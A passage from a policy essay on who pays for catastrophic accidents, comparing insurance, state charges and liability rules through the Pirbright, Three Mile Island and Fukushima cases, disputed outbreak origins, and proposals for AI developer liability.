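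| Largest share each owner could owe | Delay if all pay the same | Delay with a 30% discount for safer plants |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3.81 years | 3.64 years |
| $65 million | 3.58 years | 1.65 years |
| $105 million | 3.43 years | 0.54 years |

Raising the share from $5 million to $105 million without a discount hardly changes the delay, because installing the system saves the owner so little. It cuts the yearly chance of an accident at the owner's own plant by 0.003 percentage points, so with a $65 million share it saves an expected $1,950 or so a year. A 30% discount on that share saves the owner $19.5 million whenever any of about 100 reactors has an accident. If each reactor has a 0.03% chance of an accident a year, the chance of at least one is about 3%, so the discount is worth roughly $585,000 a year.

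These results come from a simulation rather than from observing owners. Dubin and Rothwell chose the costs and the system's effect themselves, and they assumed that owners calculate their best date exactly. Critics had argued that engineers and financial analysts can't make such fine calculations about safety. In separate work on real plants, Dubin and Rothwell found that owners whose reactors broke down more often installed the new displays sooner. They took this as a sign that owners respond to risk, though these owners may also have wanted to avoid losing more production.

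Whatever the exact numbers, an owner responds more to a price that its own precautions can change. Congress has since raised each reactor's share to about $158 million without adding a discount for safer plants. On this model, such an increase would do little to speed up safety improvements.

### When the funder pays the premium

The simulation also assumes that owners can't pass their share of an accident's cost on to electricity customers. Dubin and Rothwell note that owners usually could pass on their ordinary insurance premiums, and that an owner has less reason to prevent accidents if its customers will bear the cost. A university doing grant-funded research is in a similar position, because its funder would pay the premium or the state's charge.

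If the funder counts the premium as part of the project's cost, a safer laboratory has a better chance of winning the grant, so the university still has a reason to be careful when it applies. After the award, its financial incentive depends on the terms of the grant. Suppose the premium is $500,000 a year, and spending $100,000 on training and equipment would reduce it by $200,000. If the funder pays whatever the insurer charges, the university spends the $100,000 and the funder saves the $200,000. If the grant instead includes a fixed $500,000 for insurance and lets the university keep what it saves, the university gains $100,000 after paying for the training and equipment.

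With a fixed allowance, the university could save money by finding a less careful insurer instead of reducing the risk. A state charge avoids this because there is only one assessor. Under either system, though, the university would have to pass the saving on to its laboratories. The owner of a petrol station often both chooses the tank and pays the premium, but in a university a professor may run the laboratory while one central office buys the insurance and another maintains the ventilation. The professor may care much more about the next paper than about a saving that goes to the finance department.

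In Dubin and Rothwell's model, owners install safety equipment sooner when regulators let them recover more of its cost from customers, and later when customers will pay for an accident. This suggests a better arrangement for research, in which the funder would pay for safety equipment in full but refuse to pay any surcharge that a laboratory incurs through poor practice. The surcharge would have to come from money the laboratory could otherwise spend on research, or the professor might never notice it.

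### Whether laboratories would hide near misses

A surcharge for poor practice could also discourage laboratories from reporting mishaps. One insurer of fuel tanks raised an owner's premium by 10% to 20% after a leak. Owners still had good reason to report leaks, since inspectors or a future buyer would probably find them. Laboratories would not have that reason to report a torn glove that infected nobody, because it would leave no evidence to find.

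Suppose a laboratory pays a $2 million premium, and reporting a near miss would raise it by 10%, or $200,000, for a year. If a hidden near miss had only a 1% chance of being discovered, the fine for hiding it would have to exceed $20 million to make reporting cheaper on average. No legislature is likely to fine a university that much for hiding an incident as minor as a torn glove. Basing premiums on the number of reports could also penalise careful laboratories, because their staff notice more mistakes.

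Fear of lawsuits has a similar effect. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that when lawyers supplied by cyber insurers keep details of an attack out of the record, the insurers lose evidence about which safeguards work. Trout recommends disclosure laws and strict liability, but neither would stop an insurer from raising the premium.

Farquhar and colleagues propose that the law forbid insurers to raise premiums after a reported near miss. Tank insurance suggests that insurers might not lose much under such a rule. A tank's age and construction, which an inspector can check, could change the basic premium tenfold, far more than a past leak did. An insurer could likewise price a laboratory mainly by its equipment, training and test results. Insurers would still lose some useful evidence, because human error was the largest part of the risk in Gryphon's assessment and an inspector who visits twice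 a year sees little of it.

Another remedy is to keep the reports away from whoever sets the price. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's reporting system. American pilots report near misses to NASA rather than to the regulator that could punish them, and NASA removes identifying details. A similar body for laboratories could tell every insurer or state assessor how often gloves tear or filters fail without revealing where. That would make the average price more accurate, but it would not identify the careless laboratories.

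Such a body would still be needed if the state assessed the risk. Under the NIH proposal of August 2026, institutions would report incidents in high-containment laboratories to the agency that also decides many of their grants. A laboratory could reasonably fear that an honest report would cost it grants worth far more than any increase in an insurance premium.

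## Who pays and who is held responsible after an accident

A laboratory could not hide an outbreak on nearby farms the way it might hide a torn glove. After a serious accident, the victims need compensation and the public needs to know what went wrong. Both were difficult to achieve after foot-and-mouth virus escaped from Pirbright in 2007, even though hardly anyone doubted which site the virus came from.

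### The shared drains at Pirbright

Two laboratories at Pirbright worked with live foot-and-mouth virus. The Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research body, used small amounts in experiments, while the vaccine company Merial grew it in batches of 6,000 litres. Both disinfected their liquid waste and sent it through connected pipes to a final treatment plant that the Institute managed. Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, thought it very likely that live virus was entering the pipes from Merial and that the pipes were leaking. According to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007), Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that tree roots had broken into the pipe from Merial. The virus probably got into the soil and left the site on vehicles that passed near the first infected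 farm.

Several organisations shared responsibility for the site. A government research council owned it and employed the Institute's staff. The Institute leased the site and sub-leased part of it to Merial. The agriculture department, Defra, licensed and inspected both laboratories and was also the Institute's biggest customer. These bodies had known for years that the pipes needed replacing, but nobody had provided the money. Anderson's official review of the outbreak, *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (2008), concluded that no one had looked at the site's risks as a whole.

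Genetic tests could not show which laboratory was the source, because the outbreak virus differed from Merial's stock at five positions in its genetic code and from the Institute's at six, and that gap was too small to be useful. The HSE also found that Merial had treated its waste as required before sending it on.

Surrey County Council, which enforced the licences, decided not to prosecute. Farmers Weekly's *No prosecutions over foot-and-mouth outbreak* reports that the council could not prove which laboratory was responsible, because the laboratories shared drains. Strict liability alone would not have helped, because it removes the need to prove carelessness and the council would still have had to prove whose virus it was. A conviction would also have had little financial effect. The maximum fine was £5,000, while Anderson puts the cost of the outbreak at £47 million for Defra and £100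 million for the livestock industry.

### What the farmers recovered

Although the council brought no case, some farmers recovered their losses. Fourteen sued the two laboratories and Defra in October 2008. According to Tugendhat's (2009) judgment in *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors*, the laboratories paid seven of them in full in February 2009, eighteen months after the outbreak. The authorities had slaughtered these seven farmers' animals because the animals were infected or might have been. The laboratories admitted nothing and insisted on confidentiality. Each defendant believed that any liability lay with another.

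The other seven farmers lost their claims. Their animals stayed healthy, but the government's ban on moving livestock stopped them from selling any. English law rarely compensates people for purely financial losses caused by damage to someone else's property. The judge reasoned that if these farmers could claim, so could every haulier, slaughterhouse and auctioneer in the country. According to Old Square Chambers (2009), whose barristers represented the Institute, he applied the same limit under *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century rule that can make landowners liable when something dangerous escapes, even when they are not at fault.

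Mondaq (2009) called the ruling reassuring for liability insurers, but it also makes their premiums less reliable as estimates of harm. Suppose an escape would cost farmers $20 million in slaughtered animals and $80 million in lost sales, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but under this ruling an insurer would include only $20,000 for claims, the expected loss from slaughtered animals.

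Merial's legal bill for the lawsuit came to at least £1.14 million, and the judge ordered the farmers to pay the defendants £820,000 towards their costs as a first instalment. Even the seven farmers who had won full compensation had to contribute, because they had turned down an equally good offer the previous August.

### An invented escape under insurance

To see how each system would handle an accident, suppose the virus escapes from the animal-disease laboratory described earlier, investigators trace it to the laboratory, and farmers suffer $2 billion of damage, all of which the law recognises. The owner has $200 million and an insurance policy that pays $500 million of claims above a $10 million deductible.

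The farmers send their claims to the laboratory, which passes them to its insurer. The insurer checks the losses and whether the laboratory kept to the terms of the policy. If the laboratory had ignored an instruction to repair its drains, an ordinary policy might let the insurer refuse to pay. A law on compulsory insurance should make the insurer pay the farmers anyway and recover the money from the laboratory, since the farmers had no say in how the laboratory looked after its drains.

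After the laboratory has paid $10 million and the insurer $500 million, $1.49 billion of damage remains. If the law caps liability at $510 million, the farmers get about 26 cents for each dollar they lost, unless the government adds something. Without a cap, they can also take the owner's other $190 million, which raises their share to 35 cents and bankrupts the owner.

The insurer can then try to recover what it paid from anyone else who was at fault. Suppose a contractor sealed the drains badly and agrees to pay the insurer $100 million. The insurer's loss falls to $400 million, but the farmers are no better off unless they can sue the contractor themselves.

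The insurer will also raise the premium. Suppose it had believed that nine in ten such laboratories were careful, with a 1 in 1,800 chance of an escape each year, and that one in ten was careless, with a 1 in 200 chance. It couldn't tell which kind this one was, so it used the average of 1 in 1,000 and charged $500,000 a year before costs and profit. A careless laboratory is nine times as likely to have an escape, which exactly cancels the nine-to-one odds that this laboratory was careful. The insurer should now think it equally likely to be either. The chance of another escape is then:

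½ × 1/1,800 + ½ × 1/200 = 1/360

The premium rises to about $1.4 million because of what the accident revealed about the laboratory. The increase isn't a way of repaying the $500 million, which would take more than 500 years at that rate.

A law against raising premiums after a reported near miss should not extend to a $2 billion escape, which everyone will hear about anyway.

### The same escape under a state charge

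Under state assessment, the laboratory pays a charge equal to its full expected harm, $2 million a year. If ten similar laboratories had paid this for 20 years and the government had saved it all, the government would have $400 million, ignoring interest. Ten such laboratories would have one escape a century on average, and would take a century to pay in the $2 billion needed to cover it. The charge is therefore the right size, but if the escape comes early, the government won't yet have collected most of the money. An insurer faces the same problem and deals with it by holding capital.

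The government might instead have spent the money on risk assessments and preparing for outbreaks. That might well have prevented more harm than a savings fund could repair, but it would have left the farmers dependent on whatever the government decided to give them.

| Who pays for the $2 billion | Insurance, liability capped | Insurance, no cap | State fund after 20 years, no further liability |
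|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's owner | $10 million | $200 million | Nothing |
| Insurer | $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| Fund | Nothing | Nothing | $400 million |
| Nobody, unless the government adds more | $1,490 million | $1,300 million | $1,600 million |

The original proposal does not specify who could claim from the fund, so the legislature would have to decide. It could allow claims from farmers who lost money only because of a movement ban. Farquhar and colleagues also think a state scheme might pay faster, because nobody would have to prove in court who was liable.

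They also leave open whether a laboratory that has paid the charge can still be sued. If the charge ended its liability, the owner would lose its financial reason to fix problems that the assessor couldn't see. An owner who remained liable would object that it had already paid for the risk, so the state could keep the laboratory liable and reduce the charge by the expected cost of that liability. For an owner with $200 million, this cost would be $200,000 a year, and the charge would fall from $2 million to $1.8 million. The owner would then pay the right total on average and still have something to lose from an accident.

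### Making one operator answer for everyone

Victims can claim more quickly if the law specifies in advance who must compensate them. Liability channelling does this by making the operator of a site liable for an accident there, even if a supplier or contractor caused it. After the Pirbright outbreak, Surrey County Council made a similar proposal, that one laboratory should have ultimate responsibility for any site shared by two. The farmers could then have claimed from that laboratory at once, leaving the two laboratories to settle who was responsible for the drains.

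Nuclear law channels accident claims in two ways. In Japan, victims can sue only the operator. In the United States, they can sue other companies, but the operator's insurance and the industry's shared fund cover whoever is liable. The American Nuclear Society argues that many suppliers would have stayed out of the industry without some limit on their liability. Channelling also uses less insurance capacity, because a hundred suppliers don't each need a policy against the same accident.

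The disadvantage of channelling all liability to the laboratory is that suppliers have less reason to be careful. Suppose a faulty valve gives the animal-disease laboratory a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an escape that does $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, and a better valve would halve it for an extra $50,000 a year. If victims could sue the manufacturer, it would have a reason to sell the better valve. Under channelling, the laboratory has to ask for the better valve, and will do so only if it or its insurer knows that the valves differ. The manufacturer probably understands the valve better than either of them.

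The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident found that an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, had warned colleagues more than a year earlier that plant operators might turn off the emergency cooling too soon. The company did not pass the warning on in time, and the plant's operators made that mistake.

Channelling did not stop the owner of Three Mile Island from suing its supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, for $4 billion over the damage to its own reactor. The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983) reports that the owner settled for rebates of up to $37 million on future equipment and services, less than 1% of the claim. Channelling may therefore remove less deterrence than it seems to, at least when the customer still needs the supplier.

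### Three Mile Island

Insurers' representatives reached Harrisburg, near the plant, the day after the Three Mile Island accident of 28 March 1979. They opened an office on 31 March and handed out almost $12,000 that day. By 2 April they had advanced money to 2,400 people, mostly for living expenses while they stayed away from home. The insurers eventually paid about $1.2 million to 3,170 claimants for evacuation and $92,000 to 636 people for lost wages. They had asked people to return any money they did not spend, and according to the NRC, some did, returning several thousand dollars in total.

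Larger claims took much longer to resolve. In September 1981 the insurers agreed to pay $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund. In 1985 a judge approved settlements worth $3.3 million for 19 people who claimed injuries, including about $1.1 million for a five-year-old boy (The Christian Science Monitor, *Three Mile Island settlements total $3.3 million*). A court dismissed more than 2,000 other suits in 1996, and the last litigation ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident.

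By 1997 insurers had paid $42 million to claimants over the Three Mile Island accident and spent another $28 million, 40% of the total, on handling and fighting claims. Together this was only half of the $140 million of cover available. The accident is good evidence that insurers can pay quickly when the sums are small and the policy is large enough, but it doesn't show what would happen if claims exceeded the cover. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the yearly limit on reactor owners' contributions to larger claims could delay payments to the public.

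The company that ran the Three Mile Island plant faced criminal charges over leak tests, not over the accident itself. *Guilty plea in Three Mile Island Disaster* reports that in 1984 the company pleaded guilty to one charge and did not contest the others. It paid $45,000 in penalties and gave $1 million towards emergency planning in nearby towns.

### Fukushima

Japanese law put no limit on what the operator of a nuclear plant could owe after an accident. When a tsunami wrecked three reactors at Fukushima in March 2011, their owner, TEPCO, became liable for all the damage to the public, whether or not it had been negligent. The law exempted operators in exceptionally grave natural disasters, but the government decided that the exemption did not apply.

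The law also required TEPCO to have ¥120 billion of financial cover for the site, about $1.5 billion at the time. Private insurers had excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the state had promised to cover those in return for a fee. The state paid the ¥120 billion in November 2011. TEPCO has since paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, so the cover was little more than 1% of the total.

TEPCO could not have paid the rest alone. Within six months of the accident, parliament created a public body to lend it the money. The state took control of the company in 2012 by investing ¥1 trillion in it. TEPCO and the other nuclear operators are supposed to repay the compensation money over several decades, much of it from their customers' electricity bills.

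About six weeks after the accident, TEPCO made its first payments, giving evacuated households ¥1 million each (about $12,000) and people living alone ¥750,000. People could not file full claims until September, and the form was about 60 pages long. Most applicants did not need to prove in court who had caused the accident, because the law had already settled that. A government committee had also published guidelines on which losses TEPCO should pay for.

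Unlimited liability entitled the victims to full compensation, which a cap would have denied them. But the state provided the money, because it was unwilling to let TEPCO fail. TEPCO's shareholders lost most of the value of their shares, so they had good reason to want safer reactors. Its lenders were largely protected, so they will have less reason to worry about the next operator's safety.

### Who finds out what went wrong

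An insurer investigates an accident to decide whether to pay, whom to sue and what to charge next year. It may learn a lot, but it has no duty to share the information, which would help rivals that insure similar laboratories. A lawsuit can force both sides to hand over documents, and a trial may make them public, but most cases settle before trial. At Pirbright the two laboratories paid the seven farmers on the last working day before the first hearing, so no court decided who was to blame.

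The public inquiries revealed much more. The HSE published its final report on Pirbright on 7 September 2007, five weeks after the first case, and Spratt reported at the same time. Spratt found that Merial's site director accepted that live virus was probably entering the drains, but the Institute's safety officer did not seem to know this. An insurer that covered only one of the laboratories might never have compared the two accounts. Anderson's review followed in March 2008, and the government replied to each of his recommendations in Defra's *Government response to the Foot and Mouth Disease 2007 Review*.

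The early findings proved useful almost at once. The government made Merial and the Institute repair the drains before Merial could restart production. In November 2007, less than two weeks after Merial got its licence back, a faulty valve released live virus into the drainage system again, but this time the drains contained it. However, nobody had told the Institute that Merial had resumed production, even though the inquiries had identified poor communication as one of the problems.

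Inquiries have weaknesses too, because a government chooses whether to hold one, who leads it and what it covers, and can ignore its conclusions. An insurer has to act on what it learns or lose money. The obvious solution is to require insurers to share their findings. This already happens to some extent in nuclear power. Arceneaux and colleagues' report to Congress included American Nuclear Insurers' past claims. A similar rule for laboratories could require insurers to publish the cause of every accident they paid for, even if the amounts stayed private.

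Anderson's review also lists at least 14 escapes from research institutes or vaccine plants since 1960 that caused outbreaks of foot-and-mouth disease. Any assessor who knew how many such sites operated each year could use that list to calculate an accident rate, though the rate would leave out untraced escapes.

### When the state approved the laboratory

A state assessor may have to judge an accident that its own government helped to cause. Defra licensed the Pirbright laboratories, inspected them and provided 43% of the Institute's budget there, by Anderson's figures. Spratt puts Defra's share of the work at about 65% and warns that people could see a conflict of interest. If Defra had ordered the Institute to close until it had new drains, it would have interrupted research it was paying for and might have had to help pay for the drains.

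Defra's inspector knew that live virus was probably entering the drains, but trusted the final treatment plant to kill it. Anderson found that the inspector did his best with limited resources, that routine inspections did not test any equipment, and that the department's senior managers never heard about the danger. This looks more like neglect than a cover-up, but a department that depends on a laboratory's work has little reason to look for faults that would be expensive to fix.

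The farmers sued Defra as well, arguing that it should not have licensed laboratories whose drains it knew to be faulty. The court never ruled on whether Defra had been negligent. The owner of Three Mile Island sued its regulator for failing to warn it about a similar incident at another plant. The owner lost because American law protects many official decisions from such claims. In 2012 a Japanese parliamentary inquiry concluded that the nuclear industry had captured its regulators. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state did not have to compensate Fukushima's evacuees, reasoning that the tsunami would probably have overwhelmed stronger sea defences even if regulators had ordered them.

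These cases suggest that a state assessor usually won't pay for its mistakes unless the legislature gives victims the right to claim compensation from it. That right would encourage the assessor to be accurate, but it might also encourage it to ban even slightly dangerous research.

Moving the assessment to a separate body is a more modest remedy. After Pirbright, the British government transferred the inspection of animal-disease laboratories from Defra to the HSE, which did not fund the research. An assessor of catastrophic risk would need to be at least that independent of the departments that fund the research. It should also not investigate accidents at laboratories it has assessed, because it would be judging its own estimates.

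The problem is greatest when the state runs the laboratory itself or promises to cover its losses. The US Department of Energy, for example, owns nuclear sites that contractors operate, sets the safety rules there, and protects the contractors against liability. The Department of Energy (2023) told Congress that this protection supports safety and is cost-effective, but its own work depends on the arrangement. A charge on such a laboratory would mostly move money from one part of the government to another. Governments usually carry their own risks because they can afford to. They could still buy a modest policy for each of their most dangerous laboratories, which would at least bring in an inspector who doesn't work for the government.

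## Harm that cannot be traced to one cause or actor

A liability insurer pays only when someone shows that its client caused the harm, so its premium reflects only the risk of accidents that a court could trace to the client. The flu laboratory in the first example causes $100 million of expected harm a year. If courts could trace only one in ten of the pandemics it caused, even an insurer with no limit on its cover would expect to pay only $10 million a year. If courts could trace none, the insurer would charge nothing for the risk of a pandemic, even if it understood the danger well.

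At Pirbright, everyone at least knew which site the virus came from. Other disasters may be harder to trace because an outbreak might have started in nature, a stranger might have misused a published discovery, or several companies' AI systems might have contributed to the same damage. A loss might also be divided among so many people, in such small amounts, that no victim could prove a claim or afford to bring one.

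### Outbreaks of disputed origin

In 1977 an H1N1 flu virus that had vanished from people twenty years earlier began to spread again, first in China and the Soviet Union. Flu viruses normally change every year, but this one was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so it had probably been kept frozen. Scientists suspect a laboratory escape or a vaccine trial that went wrong. Nobody has identified the laboratory, so victims would have had no one to sue.

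It is still unresolved whether Covid-19 came from nature or a laboratory. The WHO (2025) published the findings of 27 experts, who thought the weight of the evidence pointed to animals but lacked much of the information they needed. China had not shared genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or safety records from the city's laboratories. According to U.S. Right To Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, in January 2025 the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory accident, while four other American intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards a natural origin. In June 2026 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, blamed a laboratory leak, but the agencies had still reached no definitive conclusion, as Çebi Demir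 (2026) reports in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress*.

American families have sued over Covid-19 deaths, and they lost before any court had to decide where the virus came from. In the Second Circuit's *Heath v. EcoHealth All* (2025), a widow sued a New York nonprofit that had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. For the appeal, the judges accepted her claim that the virus had leaked from the institute. They dismissed the case because her own complaint said the nonprofit had no control over the institute, so it owed her husband no legal duty. They also rejected strict liability, reasoning that biomedical research is valuable and that reasonable care could remove the danger. The order sets no precedent and concerns a funder, not a laboratory, but it weakens Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' suggestion that courts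 might apply strict liability to dangerous research without a legislature telling them to.

A New York state court reached the same result that month in *Golden v. EcoHealth Alliance, Inc*, published by FindLaw. One claim was for public nuisance, which requires a victim to have suffered a different kind of injury from everyone else. The judges held that people infected in a pandemic all suffer the same kind of injury. The claim therefore failed partly because the alleged accident had hurt so many people. The state's highest court refused to hear an appeal in May 2026.

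Missouri sued China over COVID-19. Stras (2024), in *The State of Missouri v. The Peoples Republic of China*, held that China's immunity as a sovereign state barred every claim except the one that China had hoarded protective equipment. Missouri won more than $24 billion on that claim when China did not defend the case (Dodge, *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri's COVID Suit*), but none of that money is for causing the pandemic.

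### Misuse by a stranger

Farquhar and colleagues expect that if terrorists used a published paper to make a virus, establishing the authors' liability would take a long legal dispute. They also worry that vague liability would deter researchers from useful work. American law already makes such claims difficult. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court ruled that gun manufacturers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, because they did not control the shooters. Scientists have even less control over who reads their papers. Both of the Covid-19 decisions rely on *Hamilton*.

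An insurer that ignored misuse would miss a large part of the danger, since Gryphon thought deliberate release deserved as much attention as accidents.

Two proposals for lawmakers take opposite approaches to AI developers' liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would protect developers from ordinary damages claims over what users do with their models if a private regulator certified that the developers met its standards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes their models cause. A developer that let anyone download its model would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after the release. Ball's legal protection would reduce the insurance premium for misuse to zero, so all the pressure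 for safety would have to come from the private regulator. The bill would restore the premium, but only where victims could show which model the attacker had used.

### Many contributors and many small losses

An AI system can pass through several companies before it harms anyone. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives the example of one company that supplies training data, a second that trains the model, a third that adapts it and a fourth that offers it to the public. If a user then does damage, it is hard to prove how much each contributed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders can see little of how developers manage risk, which makes it harder to trace damage to a particular design decision.

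Separate systems can also cause harm in combination. Suppose one company's model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, a second company's model writes code to exploit it, and a third company's agent carries out the attack. Each developer can reasonably say that its own system did nothing catastrophic. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) notes that it is difficult to work out which action led to which outcome even when only one AI agent is involved, and likely harder with a group. It suggests treating a group of agents as the law treats a company, which is liable for what its employees do together. Unlike a company, though, a group of agents with different owners may have no assets or address, and it may break up after an hour, leaving nobody to sue.

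Small losses create a different problem of proof. Suppose criminals using AI raise the number of online frauds in a country from 100,000 to 120,000 a year, and each victim loses $1,000. AI then causes $20 million of damage a year, but each victim has only a 1 in 6 chance of being one of the extra 20,000. No victim can prove that AI caused their loss, and few people would hire a lawyer over $1,000. A class action, in which many victims sue together, would reduce each victim's legal costs but would not improve the evidence.

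### Five laboratories and one outbreak

To compare the possible rules, suppose five laboratories in one region work with the same virus. Together they have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an outbreak that does $1 billion of damage, so their expected harm is $1 million a year. An outbreak happens, and everyone agrees that it came from one of the five, but nobody can tell which.

| Laboratory | Share of the risk | Bill if proof must exceed 50% | Bill in proportion to risk | Bill under equal assessments | Charge levied in advance, per year |
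|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Nothing | $400 million | $200 million | $400,000 |
| B | 25% | Nothing | $250 million | $200 million | $250,000 |
| C | 15% | Nothing | $150 million | $200 million | $150,000 |
| D | 10% | Nothing | $100 million | $200 million | $100,000 |
| E | 10% | Nothing | $100 million | $200 million | $100,000 |
| All five | 100% | Nothing | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 million |

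In an ordinary civil case, victims have to show that the defendant more probably than not caused the damage. Suppose a virus may have escaped from one of five laboratories, and the most likely source, laboratory A, has a 40% chance of being responsible. Every claim would fail because no laboratory is more likely than not to be the source. Insurers who foresaw this would charge all five laboratories nothing for the risk.

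Under the 50% rule, A can also benefit from its neighbours' bad record-keeping. If C, D and E had kept samples proving that their viruses didn't match, the chance that A was responsible would rise to 40/65, or 62%, and A would owe the full $1 billion.

Liability in proportion to risk gives A the right incentive. Each year A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving a $400 million bill, which costs it $400,000 a year on average, the same as the charge levied in advance. If A halved its risk, it would save $200,000 a year, equal to the expected harm it prevented. Under equal assessments it would save only $40,000 a year, because the other four laboratories would share the rest of the benefit.

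Now suppose there is an even chance that the outbreak was natural. Natural outbreaks of this kind must then also happen once in 1,000 years on average, which doubles the total number of outbreaks.

| Rule | A's bill | E's bill | Victims receive | A's average cost per year | E's average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof above 50% | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Proportion to risk | $200 million | $50 million | $500 million | $400,000 | $100,000 |
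| Equal assessments | $200 million | $200 million | $1 billion | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Charge in advance | Nothing more | Nothing more | What the state decides | $400,000 | $100,000 |

The victims would now lose even if the law let them sue all five laboratories as a group, because the chance that one of the laboratories was responsible is exactly 50%. Proportional liability halves each laboratory's bill, but each is billed twice as often, so its yearly cost stays the same. Equal assessments make the laboratories pay for natural outbreaks as well as their own. Laboratory A happens to pay the right amount, while E pays four times what it should.

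The charge in advance doesn't change, because the assessor only needs to know how dangerous the laboratories are. A court that applied proportional liability would also have to judge how likely a natural origin was, and experts can't agree on that for Covid-19. If the court put that chance at 90% when the right figure was 50%, the laboratories would pay a fifth of what they should.

### Dividing damages by market share or probability

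American courts faced a similar problem with DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Some of the women's daughters later developed cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, and few daughters could find out which one had supplied their mothers. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let them sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its sales unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills the mother took.

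Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention this approach, market-share liability, as a possible remedy when nobody can attribute a disaster to one research project. It suited the DES cases because the companies sold the same compound, so a company's sales were a fair measure of the risk it had created. Laboratories have no equivalent measure. If the five laboratories in the example each did a fifth of the experiments, a court using market shares would charge them equally, and A would pay half of what it should. In the handgun case, New York's highest court refused to use market shares because the guns were not identical and manufacturers had marketed them differently. The same objection would apply to AI models with different safeguards.

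There was also little doubt that DES had caused the cancers. A court can use market shares to divide the blame among companies, but not to decide whether any company was to blame.

Proportional liability allows for doubt about who caused a harm by multiplying the damages by the probability that the defendant caused it. Britain's highest court adopted it in 2006 for people with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, who had breathed asbestos dust while working for several employers. Parliament overturned the ruling within months. Some of those employers no longer existed, so under the ruling their former workers would have lost part of their compensation.

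Courts would also have to estimate small probabilities accurately. Suppose an outbreak does $1 trillion of damage and the chance that a particular laboratory caused it is 1 in 1,000. The laboratory should owe $1 billion. A jury that put the chance at 2% would think it was being cautious, but it would award $20 billion. Insurers would raise premiums to match, so premiums would reflect jurors' suspicion of laboratories more than the laboratories' actual risk.

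### Making each contributor liable for everything

Parliament replaced proportional liability for mesothelioma with joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, who then divide the cost among themselves. This makes most sense when all of them contributed to the harm. It would be harsh on the five laboratories, because four of them contributed nothing and E could owe $1 billion even though there is only a 10% chance that it was responsible.

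Several recent proposals would use joint and several liability for AI. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study in which mock jurors assigned blame, recommends it when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause an indivisible harm. There are precedents in Nevada and Oregon, which usually make each careless defendant pay only its own share but keep joint liability for some environmental damage. According to the study, however, the rule could be expensive for small AI companies, since a victim would pursue whoever could pay.

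The Future of Life Institute's bill would make every frontier developer in a model's "chain of development" liable for all the harm from a catastrophe. The chain includes the company that trained the original model and any frontier developer that later made it more capable. These developers could recover money from one another according to how much each had contributed. The bill would exempt ordinary users and companies that only used the model. This arrangement should help insurers, because Trout finds that insurance improves safety most when the law directs liability to one party or removes the need to prove fault.

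But the chain follows a single model and its ancestors, and the bill has no rule for unrelated models that do damage together. The bill also misses some harm spread across developers, because deaths in separate incidents count towards its minimum of 100 only if they involve the same developer's models. If two developers' models each killed 60 people in scattered accidents over a year, the bill would not apply to either.

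The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes companies jointly liable if they are responsible for the same damage. A court can presume that a product caused the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the product is likely to have caused it. The rules cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). The presumption will help people harmed by one opaque system, but probably not someone who can show only a 40% chance that a particular system was responsible.

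Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers to keep negligence as the main rule but make it easier to prove. If a model did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, a jury could hear the case without further evidence that the developer had been careless. The victim would still have to identify the model. Ramakrishnan also warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers, because the findings could be used against them in court. A company that investigates less also leaves less evidence for anyone trying to trace the harm, so he wants regulation before release as well.

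*Acting with AI* (2026) suggests that courts look at the exchanges between a user and an AI agent instead of tracing everything that happened inside the system. A record of the user's instructions and the agent's plans might show where the agent departed from what the user meant. This approach is promising when there is one user and one agent, provided somebody kept the record. It is less useful for the attack on the hospital, where three companies' systems each did part of the work and the user intended the result.

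The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld questions whether difficulty of proof justifies strict liability. In an abstract posted by Robinette, he argues that many victims already have health insurance or other cover. If AI companies must insure the same injuries, customers pay for them twice, and the extra cost could exceed the benefit of safer products. This objection is good for ordinary injuries but weaker for catastrophes, because a household's own policies rarely replace the income it loses in a pandemic. A state charge avoids most of the duplication because it is meant to discourage risk and need not pay for injuries that victims have already insured.

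### Industry pools

A pool can pay victims without anyone having to establish which member harmed them. In the United States, a tax on each dose of vaccine finances a fund for people who may have suffered side effects. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* reports that about 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. The paper recommends similar funds for AI alongside ordinary liability. But the vaccine tax is the same whatever the manufacturer's safety record, so the fund is a better model for compensating victims than for preventing accidents.

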